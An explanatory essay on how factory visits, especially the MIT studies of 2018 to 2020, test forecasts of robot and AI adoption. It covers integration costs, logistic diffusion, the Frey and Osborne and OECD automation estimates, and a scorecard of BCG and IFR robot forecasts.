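# Factory studies of robot adoption as a check on forecasts of AI's economic impact

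## Robots, integration and forecasts of diffusion

In factory studies of robot adoption, economists, engineers and political scientists visit manufacturing plants and ask managers which machines they have bought, what for, and what happened afterwards. The findings bear on economic forecasting because forecasters mostly predict automation's effects on output and jobs from what a machine can technically do, and have said little about the work of getting it into production.

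Between 2018 and early 2020, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) visited 44 manufacturers, most of them in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona. The team had read predictions that a wave of robots would replace workers within five to ten years, but was "surprised to find very few robots anywhere" (Berger, Sanneman and colleagues, *Manufacturing in America*, 2020). Yet the number of robots in the world's factories had grown by about 85% in five years, to 2.7 million in 2019, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body (*Record 2.7 Million Robots Work In Factories Around The Globe*, 2020). IFR (2026) puts the number at 5 million for 2025.

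Both observations can be true. Most of the firms the MIT team visited were small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), with fewer than 500 employees. The team did not visit any car assembly plants, although the car industry has about a third of the world's robots. Managers told the researchers that a robot's purchase price is only about a quarter of the cost of installing it. The rest goes to fitting the robot into production.

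### What counts as a robot

The IFR's *Industrial robots* follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes" (movable joints). The word "reprogrammable" excludes the single-purpose machines that have long moved parts along production lines. The definition covers the arm, its motors and sensors, its controller and the device for programming it. It excludes the gripper at the end of the arm and the fixtures that hold the workpiece, according to *Industrial robots*, a guide from the engineers' professional body IEEE, so a robot as delivered cannot pick anything up.

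A CNC (computer numerical control) machine is a computer-controlled machine tool, such as a mill or a lathe. Some have five axes and accept new programs, so the line between them and robots is not obvious. Berger and colleagues asked roboticists at MIT, who said that a robot can switch from milling to moving parts with a change of tool, whereas a CNC mill can only mill. The US Census Bureau also separates the two, and Rinehart (2024), in *ACES Robotics (Capitalized Expenditures for Robotic Equipment)*, notes that its questions on robot spending exclude CNC equipment. This distinction affects the result because several of the firms the MIT team visited had recently bought advanced CNC machines, which are new automation that a count of robots would miss.

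A cobot, short for collaborative robot, is an industrial robot meant to work near people without a cage. Makers give cobots padding, rounded edges and sensors that limit force and speed. *Best Practices for the Integration of Collaborative Robots into Workcells* (Horst, Marvel and Messina, 2021), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the name a misnomer, because only a particular use of a robot can be collaborative. Each use needs its own risk assessment, which may show that the robot needs the fencing the buyer hoped to avoid. Cobots are also generally slower than other robots and lift less.

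A workcell is a robot together with its grippers, conveyors, sensors, controls and guarding. Integration is the work of fitting a new machine, or an AI system, into an existing process, and it includes programming, redesign, testing and training. Many manufacturers hire an integrator, a firm that designs, installs and programs workcells. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) cites one large integrator as saying that robots are now inexpensive but integration is not. Even a small change to a production line can mean calling the integrator back. This is hardest on high-mix, low-volume producers, which make many different products in small batches and may never win an anchor job, a single order large enough to pay for a new machine. Large firms have difficulty with retrofits, where they automate an existing plant and must connect new robots to equipment 15 or 20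 years old. A new plant designed around the robots avoids much of this difficulty.

### From purchase to production

Rimeco Products is a family-owned machine shop outside Cleveland that makes tubing components for the aerospace industry. Its president wanted to automate, and MAGNET, a local centre in the federally funded network that advises small manufacturers, began by studying several candidate jobs. It chose machine tending for a high-volume part. A cobot would load blanks into a CNC mill and remove the finished parts.

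NIST's *Innovative Automation Solution Boosts Operational Efficiency* lists what the job required besides the arm and the mill. MAGNET installed a safety system, designed and built fixtures to present the raw blanks to the arm and collect the finished pieces, and made special tooling for the end of the arm. Its engineers programmed the robot and wrote new programs for the mill so that the two machines would stay synchronized. They also added an inspection routine that adjusts the mill's tool settings as it runs. People still reload the blanks and change the tools.

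Much of that work was specific to one part on one mill, so the shop would have to redo some of it for a different part. NIST reports $55,000 of new investment and $10,000 of cost savings. If the savings recur every year, which NIST does not specify, they would cover the investment in five and a half years. Rimeco's president called such a project "very difficult to fund" and to staff, though the shop has since bought two more robots.

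Integration can also go quickly. According to NIST's *Coventry Industries*, the Michigan firm of that name, which has 24 employees, had a machine-tending cobot in production within a few days, and its operators could program the cobot for different parts within hours. The first unattended run added 14 hours of production to the day. The advisory network publishes cases like these two as success stories, so they show what is possible but not how common it is.

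A factory can buy a robot and then leave it unused for years. SME Media's *Productivity in the Palmetto State* (2024), a trade-press article, describes Screwmatics, a South Carolina parts maker that spent $130,000 on a machine-loading robot about ten years earlier. The robot kept stopping, and people were faster even when it ran. The integrator came almost weekly, charged for each visit and would not train the staff beyond the basics. The company eventually pushed the robot into a corner, although the vice president, Billy Hogge, insists there was nothing wrong with it. Years later, short of workers and encouraged by some cheaper cobots, Hogge hired a different integrator, and the old robot went back to loading machines.

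### Capability, exposure, adoption and intensity

The Screwmatics robot could still load a lathe while it sat unused in the corner. Its technical capability stayed the same when its use stopped and later resumed. Discussions of automation often confuse capability with use, and four quantities need separate names.

Technical capability is whether a machine can do a task at all under stated conditions, which one good demonstration can establish. Exposure is the share of tasks or jobs that the technology could technically perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is the share of firms that use the technology at all, and intensity is how much of those firms' work it does.

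An imaginary region has 100 machine shops, each with 20 machines. Engineers judge that a robot could load 12 of the 20 machines in every shop, so exposure is 60%. Ten shops have bought a robot, which makes adoption 10%. Each of these shops uses its robot on two machines, so intensity among adopters is also 10%. Robots load 20 of the region's 2,000 machines, or 1%. A forecaster who took exposure as a measure of use would overstate use by a factor of 60.

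Robot intensity is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually count machines instead. *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023) measures it as robots per employee and finds that both adoption and intensity depend much more on a plant's size than on its age. The share of plants with robots can therefore differ a good deal from the share of workers employed in those plants.

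### The S-shaped curve

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. Economists often describe this with a logistic curve:

s(t) = S / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share of firms, or of work, that the technology has reached by time t. S is the ceiling, the share it will eventually reach. The curve passes half the ceiling at time t0, and k sets the speed of diffusion.

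The usual explanation for the shape is imitation. In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield proposed a model of how an innovation spreads from firm to firm, and researchers have since applied it to dozens of cases, from diesel locomotives to numerically controlled machine tools. Mansfield (1990), in *Robots and the Imitation Process*, applied it to industrial robots in Japan and the United States. In a logistic process the share grows at the rate k × s × (1 − s/S). Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and it slows again later because few firms are left to copy them.

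A convenient measure of speed is the time the technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The term exp(−k(t − t0)) equals 9 at 10% and 1/9 at 90%, so the two points fall ln 9/k before and after the midpoint. They are therefore 2 ln 9/k apart, or about 4.4/k. The rise takes ten years if k is 0.44 a year and twenty if k is 0.22.

Early data give little indication of which of these applies, because the ceiling has to be estimated from other evidence. The IFR reports that the world stock of robots grew 85% in five years, or about 12% a year with continuous compounding. If the stock was still far below its ceiling, k is about 0.12 and the passage from 10% to 90% takes some 36 years. If it was already halfway there, k is about 0.25 and the passage takes 18 years. The stock is also a count of machines, so it is only a rough guide to the share of work they do.

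Integration lowers S when a shop's orders are too small ever to repay a workcell, and the economic effect is then permanently smaller. It lowers k when a shop would gain from a workcell but has to wait for money, engineers or a competent integrator, so the same effect arrives later.

Forecasters of AI's impact also care about the diffusion lag, the time between a technology being able to do a task and doing much of it across the economy. This lag includes the years before there is a product to sell, which the curve leaves out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, thinks many bad predictions come from jumping between stages. Brooks allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware, and reshaping an economy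 takes over 50. Hype has its own, much shorter timescale. One of Brooks's examples is the self-driving car, which was already the subject of a talk about motorway driving near Munich in 1987 and still accounts for a tiny share of cars in San Francisco. Brooks picked the examples, so the figures are an experienced engineer's judgement, not a measured average.

### Checking a forecast against a factory

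A macroeconomic forecast of automation estimates an economy-wide measure, such as output, productivity or employment, at a given date. The forecaster has to estimate how much work the technology could do, how much of that work firms will hand over and by when, and the gain on each piece of it. The second estimate depends on an assumption about firms' behaviour, often simply that they buy the machine once it costs less than the worker.

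The MIT team studied that behaviour directly in a field study. They asked managers what technology they had bought in the past five years, what skills it required, where they had found people with those skills, and what had happened to the person who ran the old machine. They asked these questions in formal interviews and again while walking the factory floor. They had studied more than half of the firms in an earlier project, so they could compare those shops in 2012 with the same shops in 2018 or later. They also got back in touch with firms in 2020, during the pandemic.

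Economists have argued for this kind of work before. *Industrial Technology and Productivity* (2000), a project of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and the Sloan Foundation, aimed to bring plant visits and interviews into economic research. Participants included Susan Helper, who later joined the MIT team, and the productivity economist Robert Gordon. Gordon's *Reflections on Pin Factory Visits* (2000) describes visits to a steelworks, a biotechnology company and several car and car-parts plants, and takes its title from Adam Smith's example of the division of labour.

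National totals have to come from surveys and company records, because Gordon's handful of plants and the MIT visits can't be added up into a figure for the United States. For the MIT visits, Berger and colleagues drew their original smaller firms from a list of companies that had doubled their sales between 2004 and 2008 while adding staff, and they reached the large firms through contacts and referrals.

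Factory visits can still provide evidence against a forecast, because a forecast for a distant year implies something about the years before it. Suppose robot adoption were to rise from 10% of its ceiling in 2017 to 90% in 2027. On a logistic curve, it would reach 21% by 2019, about double the starting share, and researchers visiting factories that year should have seen many recently bought robots. Berger and colleagues made much the same argument, but without calculating the curve.

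The argument is weaker if the adoption curve had only just begun. At the same speed, a technology needs about five and a half years to climb from 1% of its ceiling to 10%, and early in that climb a factory visitor would see almost no sign of it. A low count of robots therefore fits both a slow curve and the start of a fast one. The managers' reasons for not buying robots help distinguish the two. An owner who is waiting for the price to fall will probably buy when it does, while one whose orders change every few weeks needs a robot that is much easier to set up again.

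## How economists and consultancies forecast automation by robots

The predictions that worried the MIT team came from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), a 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey and a 2018 report by the World Economic Forum, among others. Berger and colleagues object that these publications infer large-scale use directly from what machines could do, and massive job losses from that use.

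Whether the objection is fair depends on what the author was forecasting. A forecast of use can be checked later because it gives a quantity, such as the number of robots installed, and a year. Low robot use in a later year cannot refute a forecast of potential, which estimates only how much work could be automated. Frey and Osborne's 47%, the best-known figure of the 2010s, was an estimate of potential that many readers took for a forecast of use.

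### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Earlier economists had mostly assumed that computers would replace people only in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne argued that machine learning had removed this limit. They thought that a machine with enough data could do almost any task outside three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects), creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

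They began with a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of what each job involves. They marked an occupation 1, for automatable, only if they thought "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, and 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

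They then chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creativity, and four ratings covered social skills such as negotiation and caring for others. With these ratings and the 70 labels they trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns a flexible relationship from labelled examples. It calculates a score f for each occupation and turns the score into a probability that the occupation is automatable:

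P = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

A score of zero gives 50%, which is also roughly where an occupation ends up if it resembles none of the 70.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and comparing its output with their labels for the other half. They repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the classifier ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. The labels therefore followed a pattern that it could learn from the nine ratings. The test could not show whether the labels were correct, because the only answers available to check against were the researchers' own judgements.

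Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to 702 occupations, which covered 97% of American employment in 2010. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%, and these occupations employed 47% of workers. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones. The method counts whole occupations, so raising an occupation's probability from 69% to 71% would add all of its workers to the high-risk share.

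The paper is vague about timing. Frey and Osborne describe the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also wrote that they were not trying to forecast how the mix of occupations would change. Yet they suggested reading the probabilities as a "rough timeline", and expected a first wave of automation to replace most workers in transport and logistics, along with much of office work and factory production. Berger and colleagues therefore had some reason to treat the paper as a dated forecast, but they gave it five to ten years, which is shorter than its own horizon. They visited factories five to seven years after 2013, too early to learn much about 2033.

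Frey and Osborne considered how work could be redesigned for machines. They described how Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought in 2012, avoided a hard navigation problem by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. They also described how prefabrication moves building work into factories, where robots can do more of it. In their method, such redesign widens the set of tasks that machines can do, but its cost to a firm does not affect the 47% estimate.

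### Tasks instead of occupations

In Frey and Osborne's ranking, bookkeeping clerks have a 98% chance of being automatable and retail salespeople 92%. But *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) reports that only 24% of the clerks and 4% of the salespeople can do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. People with the same job title do different tasks, and most of them do some that are hard to automate.

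Arntz and colleagues therefore scored individual workers, using an international survey of adult skills in which people report the tasks they perform. The survey records occupations only in broad groups, so each American respondent could match several of Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Arntz and colleagues estimated how those probabilities varied with people's tasks and with characteristics such as education and firm size. They used the estimates to judge which probability best fit each respondent, and repeated the two steps until the results settled. They then used the final equation to score the American workers and those in 20 other countries.

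Only 9% of American workers had an automation probability of 70% or more. The average across the 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. Other researchers had applied Frey and Osborne's probabilities directly to each country's occupations, which gave 59% for Germany.

Arntz and colleagues derived their lower figure from Frey and Osborne's scores, not from a more cautious view of what machines can do, so any mistakes in the original 70 labels affect both estimates. Much of the difference comes from the 70% cut-off. Once individual tasks enter the calculation, most scores move towards the middle. A clerk whose score falls from 95% to 65% is no longer counted, although a machine might still be able to do a good part of the clerk's work. Some of that movement is probably a statistical by-product, since the values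 a regression predicts usually vary less than the data it starts from. However, Arntz and colleagues cite a German study that used a different method and found 15%, much closer to their 12% than to 59%.

The 9% is also an estimate of how many jobs could be automated. ZEW's *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*, a press release from the three economists' institute, describes it as the share of jobs that will be "technically automatable" within two decades. Arntz and colleagues warn against equating it with job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch tasks and new technology also creates jobs. *AI and jobs*, a review of the research by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), finds that the widespread employment effects people feared from the AI tools of the 2010s have not materialised. This counts against reading 47% as a forecast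 of unemployment by the early 2020s, but it doesn't show how much work machines could have done.

### When a machine is cheaper than a worker

Arntz and colleagues also point out that Frey and Osborne asked only whether a machine could do a job, and ignored whether it would be cheaper than a person. Prices do matter in the task model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in the late 2010s. They treat production as a long list of tasks. A firm can give each task to a worker or, where the technology exists, to a machine, and it picks whichever costs less per unit of output. If a worker earns W an hour and completes γL units in that time, while a machine costs R an hour and completes γK units, the task passes to the machine when

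R / γK < W / γL

A firm automates a task only if a machine can do it and is cheaper than a worker. In much of their analysis, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that any machine able to do a task is also cheaper. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means that firms in the model automate each task as soon as a machine can do it.

Integration belongs on the left-hand side. Suppose it costs F, and the workcell runs for H hours before the firm has to do the integration again for a different product. The condition becomes

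(R + F/H) / γK < W / γL

A forecaster who takes R from the price of a robot leaves out F/H. For example, a machine shop might have two loading jobs, each done by a worker who costs $30 an hour and loads 60 parts an hour, or 50 cents a part. A robot loads 40 parts an hour. Its arm costs $40,000 and lasts 20,000 hours, about ten years of single shifts, which comes to $2 an hour. Power and upkeep add $3, for a total of $5 an hour, or 12.5 cents a part. By this calculation, the shop should automate both jobs.

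If the arm is only a quarter of the installed cost, as managers told Berger and colleagues, integration adds another $120,000. For a part that the shop will make for all ten years, that sum is spread over 20,000 hours. It adds $6 an hour and raises the cost of loading to 27.5 cents a part, which is still cheaper than the worker. If the order ends after 3,000 hours, integration adds $40 an hour, and the robot's cost rises to about $1.13 a part, more than twice what the worker costs.

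With these numbers, the robot breaks even at 8,000 hours, or four years of single shifts. Halving the price of the arm lowers this only to 7,500 hours, while halving the cost of integration lowers it to 4,000. The example ignores interest. It also assumes that nothing carries over from one product to the next, which is pessimistic, because a shop could probably keep the safety fencing. Leaving out integration also overstates the savings on jobs that do go to robots. In the first job, the robot saves 22.5 cents a part when integration is included, compared with 37.5 cents when it is left out.

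Frey and Osborne, citing the IFR, expected the price of advanced robots to fall from $100,000–$150,000 to $50,000–$75,000 within a decade, and thought more users would inevitably be able to afford them. Arms did become affordable. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) values the 422,271 robots installed in 2018 at $16.5 billion without software and peripherals, or about $39,000 each. The two prices may not cover the same kind of robot, but arms at this price were on sale when the MIT team found hardly any in small shops.

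H also varies from firm to firm. Waldman-Brown's *Redeployment or Robocalypse?* (2020) describes the small Ohio factories the MIT team visited. It criticises Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 study of robots and American jobs for assuming that similar industries use robots uniformly, whatever a firm's size, productivity or location. This assumption probably matters less in a study of the past, where the number of robots is already known, than in a forecast. A forecaster who gives every metalworking firm the H of a large car-parts supplier will greatly overestimate the number of robots in shops whose orders last a few weeks.

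### Boston Consulting Group's forecast for 2025

In February 2015 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published a forecast of robot use that did include a cost test. Its consultants had noticed, as the MIT researchers would a few years later, how much factory work people still did by hand. They attributed this to the robots' cost and limitations, and expected both to change soon.

BCG estimated how quickly firms would adopt five common robot setups in 21 industries and 25 countries, more than 2,600 combinations in all. It expected installations to accelerate once robots became cheap enough relative to labour. According to *Robots will perform 25% of industrial work by 2025* (2015), a summary on the website Consultancy.uk, electrical equipment makers would reach that point in 2018 and furniture makers in 2023. BCG's cost estimate for a spot-welding robot covered the whole system, including integration,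 at $133,000 in 2015 and $103,000 ten years later.

BCG underestimated the total number of robots. It expected the world's stock to grow by about 10% a year, from 1.4 million to 4 million in 2025. The actual number was 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). BCG also expected annual shipments to reach more than 500,000 robots by 2025, or more than 700,000 in an aggressive scenario. Factories installed just over 600,000.

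BCG was much less accurate about each country's share of robots. Krauskopf (2015) reported for Reuters that China, the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea accounted for about 80% of purchases and that BCG expected them to keep that share, which they did almost exactly. But BCG forecast slightly over 20% for China and almost 20% for the United States. In 2025 China took 59% of new robots and the United States about 6%. The error is large whether BCG meant new robots or all robots in use, which Consultancy.uk's summary leaves unclear.

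Wages cannot explain this, since labour costs more in the United States than in China. Long production runs may be part of the reason. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones in China, was already investing in robots in the early 2010s, and a company that makes huge numbers of the same phone can spread the cost of integrating them over many units.

BCG's best-known prediction was that robots would do about 25% of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10%. Business Standard's *Robotics revolution to redefine manufacturing* describes this as a share of all tasks, but Food Engineering, a trade magazine, describes it as a share of "automatable tasks". The starting figure of 10% looks too high for all tasks. In 2018 the world had 99 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, by the IFR's count. To do a tenth of the work measured in hours, each robot would have had to do the work of 11 people, but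 a robot that works at a person's pace around the clock replaces only three or four. The narrower definition is therefore more plausible, though a count of robots can't show whether the share reached 25%.

BCG also calculated, in *Takeoff in Robotics Will Power the Next Productivity Surge in Manufacturing* (2015), that manufacturing labour could cost 16% less on average in 2025 than it would if robots had not taken off. Nobody can check this directly, because the comparison is with an imaginary 2025.

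### The trade body's forecasts and the scorecard

The IFR regularly forecasts how many robots factories will install over the next few years. Insurance Journal's *Robotic Figures* (2013) reported a forecast of 162,000 for 2013 and growth of 6% a year to 2016, which implies about 193,000 in 2016. Vision Systems Design's *IFR* (2014) reported a forecast of 200,000 for 2014 and growth of about 12% a year to 2017, or 281,000 in 2017. Both forecasts were far too low. Factories installed over 300,000 robots in 2016 and almost 400,000 in 2017.

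The IFR then became too optimistic. Its *Foreword WR 2018 Industrial Robots* (2018) forecast more than 600,000 installations in 2021, and Manufacturing AUTOMATION, a trade magazine, reported the figure as about 630,000. Actual installations that year were 517,385, according to the IFR's *World Robotics Report* (2022). The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall, because installations had already fallen to 373,000 in 2019, below the IFR's forecast of 420,870 for that year.

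The IFR's recent short-range forecasts have been closer. Its *Record 4 Million Robots on Factory Floors Worldwide* predicted 541,000 installations for 2024, and Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* reports that the actual number was 542,076, 2% below the 2022 peak. The IFR expected 575,000 for 2025, according to Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026).

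| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, 2013 | Installations in 2016 | About 193,000 | Over 300,000 | Far too low |
| IFR, 2014 | Installations in 2017 | About 281,000 | Almost 400,000 | Far too low |
| BCG, 2015 | Robots in use in 2025 | 4 million | 5 million | Too low |
| BCG, 2015 | Installations in 2025 | Over 500,000, or over 700,000 in the aggressive scenario | Over 600,000 | Between the two |
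| BCG, 2015 | Five largest markets' share in 2025 | About 80% | About 81% | Correct |
| BCG, 2015 | China's share in 2025 | Just over 20% | 59% of installations | Far too low |
| BCG, 2015 | US share in 2025 | Almost 20% | About 6% of installations | Far too high |
| BCG, 2015 | Robots' share of tasks in 2025 | About 25% | Unknown | Not possible to score |
| IFR, 2018 | Installations in 2021 | Over 600,000 | 517,385 | Too high |
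| IFR, 2019 | Installations in 2019 | 420,870 | 373,000 | Too high |
| IFR, 2019 | Installations in 2022 | 583,520 | About 553,000 | Slightly too high |
| IFR, 2024 | Installations in 2024 | 541,000 | 542,076 | Correct |
| IFR, 2025 | Installations in 2025 | 575,000 | Over 600,000 | Slightly too low |

The table leaves out Frey and Osborne's 47% and Arntz and colleagues' 9% because neither estimate can be tested against the number of robots in any year.

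The dated forecasts made from 2013 to 2015 mostly underestimated how many robots the world would buy, so forecasters do not always exaggerate. The IFR seems to have expected recent trends to continue. Its forecasts were too low just before a boom in which installations grew by 19% a year between 2013 and 2018, and too high at the end of that boom. Growth from 2018 to 2025 averaged about 5% a year.

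The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, only had to predict robot sales three years ahead, yet its forecasts were wrong by as much as a third. The IFR now forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If its errors are similar to those in its three-year forecasts since 2013, the 2029 figure could be between about 700,000 and 1.25 million.

World totals also don't show the large differences between countries. Between 2018 and 2025, annual robot installations rose by more than 40% worldwide but fell in the United States from 40,373 to just under 38,500.

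## Visits to American factories: the MIT studies of 2018 to 2020

The MIT team asked plant managers why American factories buy so few robots, which installation totals do not explain. The interviews took place during a boom, when firms complained that they could not find workers.

Berger and colleagues interviewed 44 manufacturers, of which 34 were SMEs and ten were American divisions of large multinationals. They also spoke to 21 local institutions, such as community colleges, unions and trade associations, and visited 11 German companies known for advanced manufacturing. The American firms ranged from a metal stamper, whose owner described it as being on "the cutting edge of low tech", to a photonics company.

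The researchers concentrated on small firms because they have fallen behind larger ones. In the early 1970s, plants with more than 500 workers shipped about 22% more per employee than smaller plants did. By 2012 the gap was 96%. Small and medium-sized firms account for 98.4% of American manufacturing establishments but 43% of manufacturing workers, so a finding about them leaves out more than half of those workers.

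### How many robots the team found

Of the 34 small and mid-sized enterprises (SMEs), one Ohio car-parts supplier had almost all the robots. Japanese suppliers had bought it and brought it into their networks. By 2018 it had 105 robots in the plants it managed, and its Ohio workforce had grown from 120 to 260. The other 33 SMEs had bought only a handful of robots in five years. *The robot apocalypse is hard to find in America's small and mid-sized factories*, a 2021 Reuters article by Aeppel, gives slightly different numbers from the MIT team's.

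| SMEs visited | Berger and colleagues | Aeppel |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio car-parts supplier | 105 robots in 2018 | Robots bought "in large numbers" |
| All other Ohio firms | One robot bought | One robot bought |
| Arizona firms | Three robots bought | Three firms bought "a handful" |
| Massachusetts firms | One robot bought | One firm bought two |

The differences for Arizona and Massachusetts are too small to matter. The Ohio figure is more doubtful. Waldman-Brown, who wrote up the Ohio visits separately, lists one firm that had bought robotic laser-welding cells, and also a purchase of new welding robots to work alongside manual welders. Berger and colleagues mention a company that bought a "third robotic welding cell". Waldman-Brown looked back seven years, so some of these purchases may fall outside the five-year window. If none do, two or three of the other Ohio firms had bought robots,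 rather than one.

On Aeppel's numbers, six of the 34 SMEs (18%) had bought a robot. If the 34 had been a random sample, that would be compatible with a true share of about 8% to 34%, so the number of buyers alone can't rule out fast diffusion. The buyers' limited use of their robots is better evidence against it. Berger and colleagues found that the few companies with robots used each one for a single operation. Intensity was close to zero at all but one company.

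Robots were also scarce in the ten large firms, although the team visited no car assembly plants. One Pennsylvania plant had used robots to make parts, but when demand for those parts fell sharply, its parent company moved the work and the robots to another division. When the team visited, the plant had no robots, though its managers were trying one out for quality control.

The companies had few robots, but virtually all of them had bought new equipment and software in the previous five years, including CNC machines, laser and water-jet cutters, 3D printers, sensors and design programs. Some of these purchases brought large gains. At a company that makes pipe-repair parts, one CNC machine did six steps that had needed six machines, and work that could take eight weeks now took a day or two. A forecaster who predicted rapid robot adoption in these shops would have been wrong about the robots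 but might still have been right about productivity.

### Waiting for an anchor job

Gent Machine, a 55-employee firm in Cleveland, makes parts for refrigerators, airbags and hydraulic pumps. According to Aeppel, it won a contract in about 2013 to supply fasteners for Tesla's battery packs, and Tesla soon became its largest customer. Gent twice considered automating the assembly work but did not buy the robots, because Tesla never promised that the orders would last long enough to pay for them. Rich Gent, who runs the firm with his brother, said they would definitely have automated if they had known how long the business would last. Tesla took the work away in 2021.

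Gent had money for new machines and was willing to buy them. It spent about $500,000 a year on equipment between 2011 and 2019. It bought a CNC machine for $1.6 million that cut the time to make each Tesla part from 38 seconds to 7. After Tesla left as a customer, Gent used the machine to make another part. A robot cell built to assemble one kind of fastener would probably have been much harder to reuse.

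The term "anchor job" comes from the owner of the laser-welding firm, who used it for the large car-industry contract that had justified the welding cells. The need for such a contract came up in five of Waldman-Brown's interviews. The owner of a company that makes metal roofing parts told the team that he "really wanted" a robot, and had once almost won a job big enough to pay for it.

Small manufacturers also want their money back quickly. Nick Pinkston, whose company Volition makes software for robotics engineers, told Aeppel that these firms think in terms of payback periods as short as three or six months, depending on the contract. A loading robot that saves $17 an hour after power and upkeep would save $17,000 in six months of single shifts, or about 1,000 hours. That is less than half the price of a $40,000 arm, before integration costs. A moderately cheaper arm makes little difference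 under such a strict payback rule.

High-mix production makes a large order less likely. A typical firm in the study sold parts to defence, semiconductor, medical and sporting-goods companies. One Arizona firm with 225 employees makes some 16,000 varieties of load cells, which measure force. It uses robots and automated inspection for the higher-volume varieties. For many of the rest, people in the same building assemble tiny parts by hand under magnifiers. The firm plainly knows how to use robots, but it doesn't have enough identical work to use them more widely.

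Defence contracts often served as anchor jobs. Of 27 Ohio companies, 15 had held at least one since 2008, and several managers told Berger and colleagues that this work had motivated them to buy new equipment and helped them finance it. Stackpole reports in *Future manufacturing* that about 40% of small manufacturers in a wider MIT survey had held a defence contract in the previous ten years.

### After the purchase

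The one robot that Berger and colleagues counted in the rest of Ohio also depended on a defence customer. A family metalworking firm that did 60% of its business with Navy contractors bought a six-axis robot to weld large tubular sections, because the Navy had urged it to use robotic welding. The firm already had a certificate for automated welding, but the Navy took another four years to certify the robot's welds as reliable. The delay held up funding and led the more conservative members of the family to question again whether to buy equipment before they had orders. When the researchers visited, only five people could use the robot, all welding engineers with degrees from Ohio State University.

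An Arizona company took almost seven years to find the one operation its robot could perform well. When the researchers asked why, the managers blamed "hubris" and said, "We thought we could get it to do more than it could."

Some of these limits come from grippers and sensors. Others come from cost, because a different task means changing the whole workcell, and the robot itself is only about a quarter of the installed price. Small firms often lack the skills to do this work themselves, but most of those that had dealt with integrators spoke badly of them and worried about giving away company secrets. One chief executive claimed that integrators win business by telling a customer's competitors how they solved its problems. Berger and colleagues do not know whether this is true, but a widespread belief of this kind can stop a sale even if it is false. They also cite unpublished research by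 Susan Helper and others that takes a more positive view of integrators.

Firms found it easier to buy sensors and software than to use the data they produced. An Ohio maker of storage and construction equipment spent $250,000 on a system that records what each employee is doing and how long it takes. The system cut the time managers needed to find a slow production line from more than a week to a couple of hours. But they had not worked out what to do with most of the data, and the team heard the same complaint from firms of every size. A senior manager at a multinational said that customers end up with "connected chaos" because they want to begin with artificial intelligence before they have standardised their processes.

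Software for a well-defined task could spread through a shop quickly. A defence contractor with 95 workers bought a 3D programming package for its new five-axis CNC machine and chose four workers to learn it. One of them, who had doubted he could, taught himself from half-hour YouTube videos. Calculating the curve of a jet-engine blade had once taken weeks of trial and error, but the program did it in seconds. The company began to accept jobs it used to turn down. The shop did not have to move a machine or put up a fence to use the software, which may explain much of the difference from the robots.

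### Old machines beside new ones

Small firms rarely scrapped an old machine when they bought a newer one. One metalworking company still ran Davenport milling machines that the owner's father had bought in the 1940s, next to CNC machines from the past decade. The owner was looking for more Davenports and bought them when other shops closed.

The shop kept its old Davenports for practical reasons. According to Berger and colleagues, they produced more parts than the new CNC machines, and more precise ones. But they took about 20 hours to set up for each job and needed machinists with many years of experience. A younger worker with an eight-week certificate could often set up a CNC machine in a few hours. Suppose the CNC machine takes three hours to set up and ten seconds longer to make each part. The Davenport then saves time only on orders above about 6,100 parts. A shop with both can bid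 for a wider range of work, and this one grew from 15 workers in 2009 to 55.

Other owners upgraded their existing machines. The low-tech metal stamper wanted a robot because it would waste less material, but was waiting for a large enough job. Meanwhile, it fitted its mechanical presses with computerised feeds and sensors that detect defects. It also began to design parts for customers. Its revenue per employee rose from $300,000 in 2012 to $550,000 in 2020, not adjusted for inflation.

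Waldman-Brown also heard that the risk of breakdowns was a reason to keep old equipment. When asked whether a robot could take over a simple repetitive task, the worker doing it answered, "that's just another thing that'll break." If one new machine replaces several old ones and then breaks down, production stops. Computerised equipment can also be harder to diagnose and repair than a manual machine that may only need its knobs adjusted.

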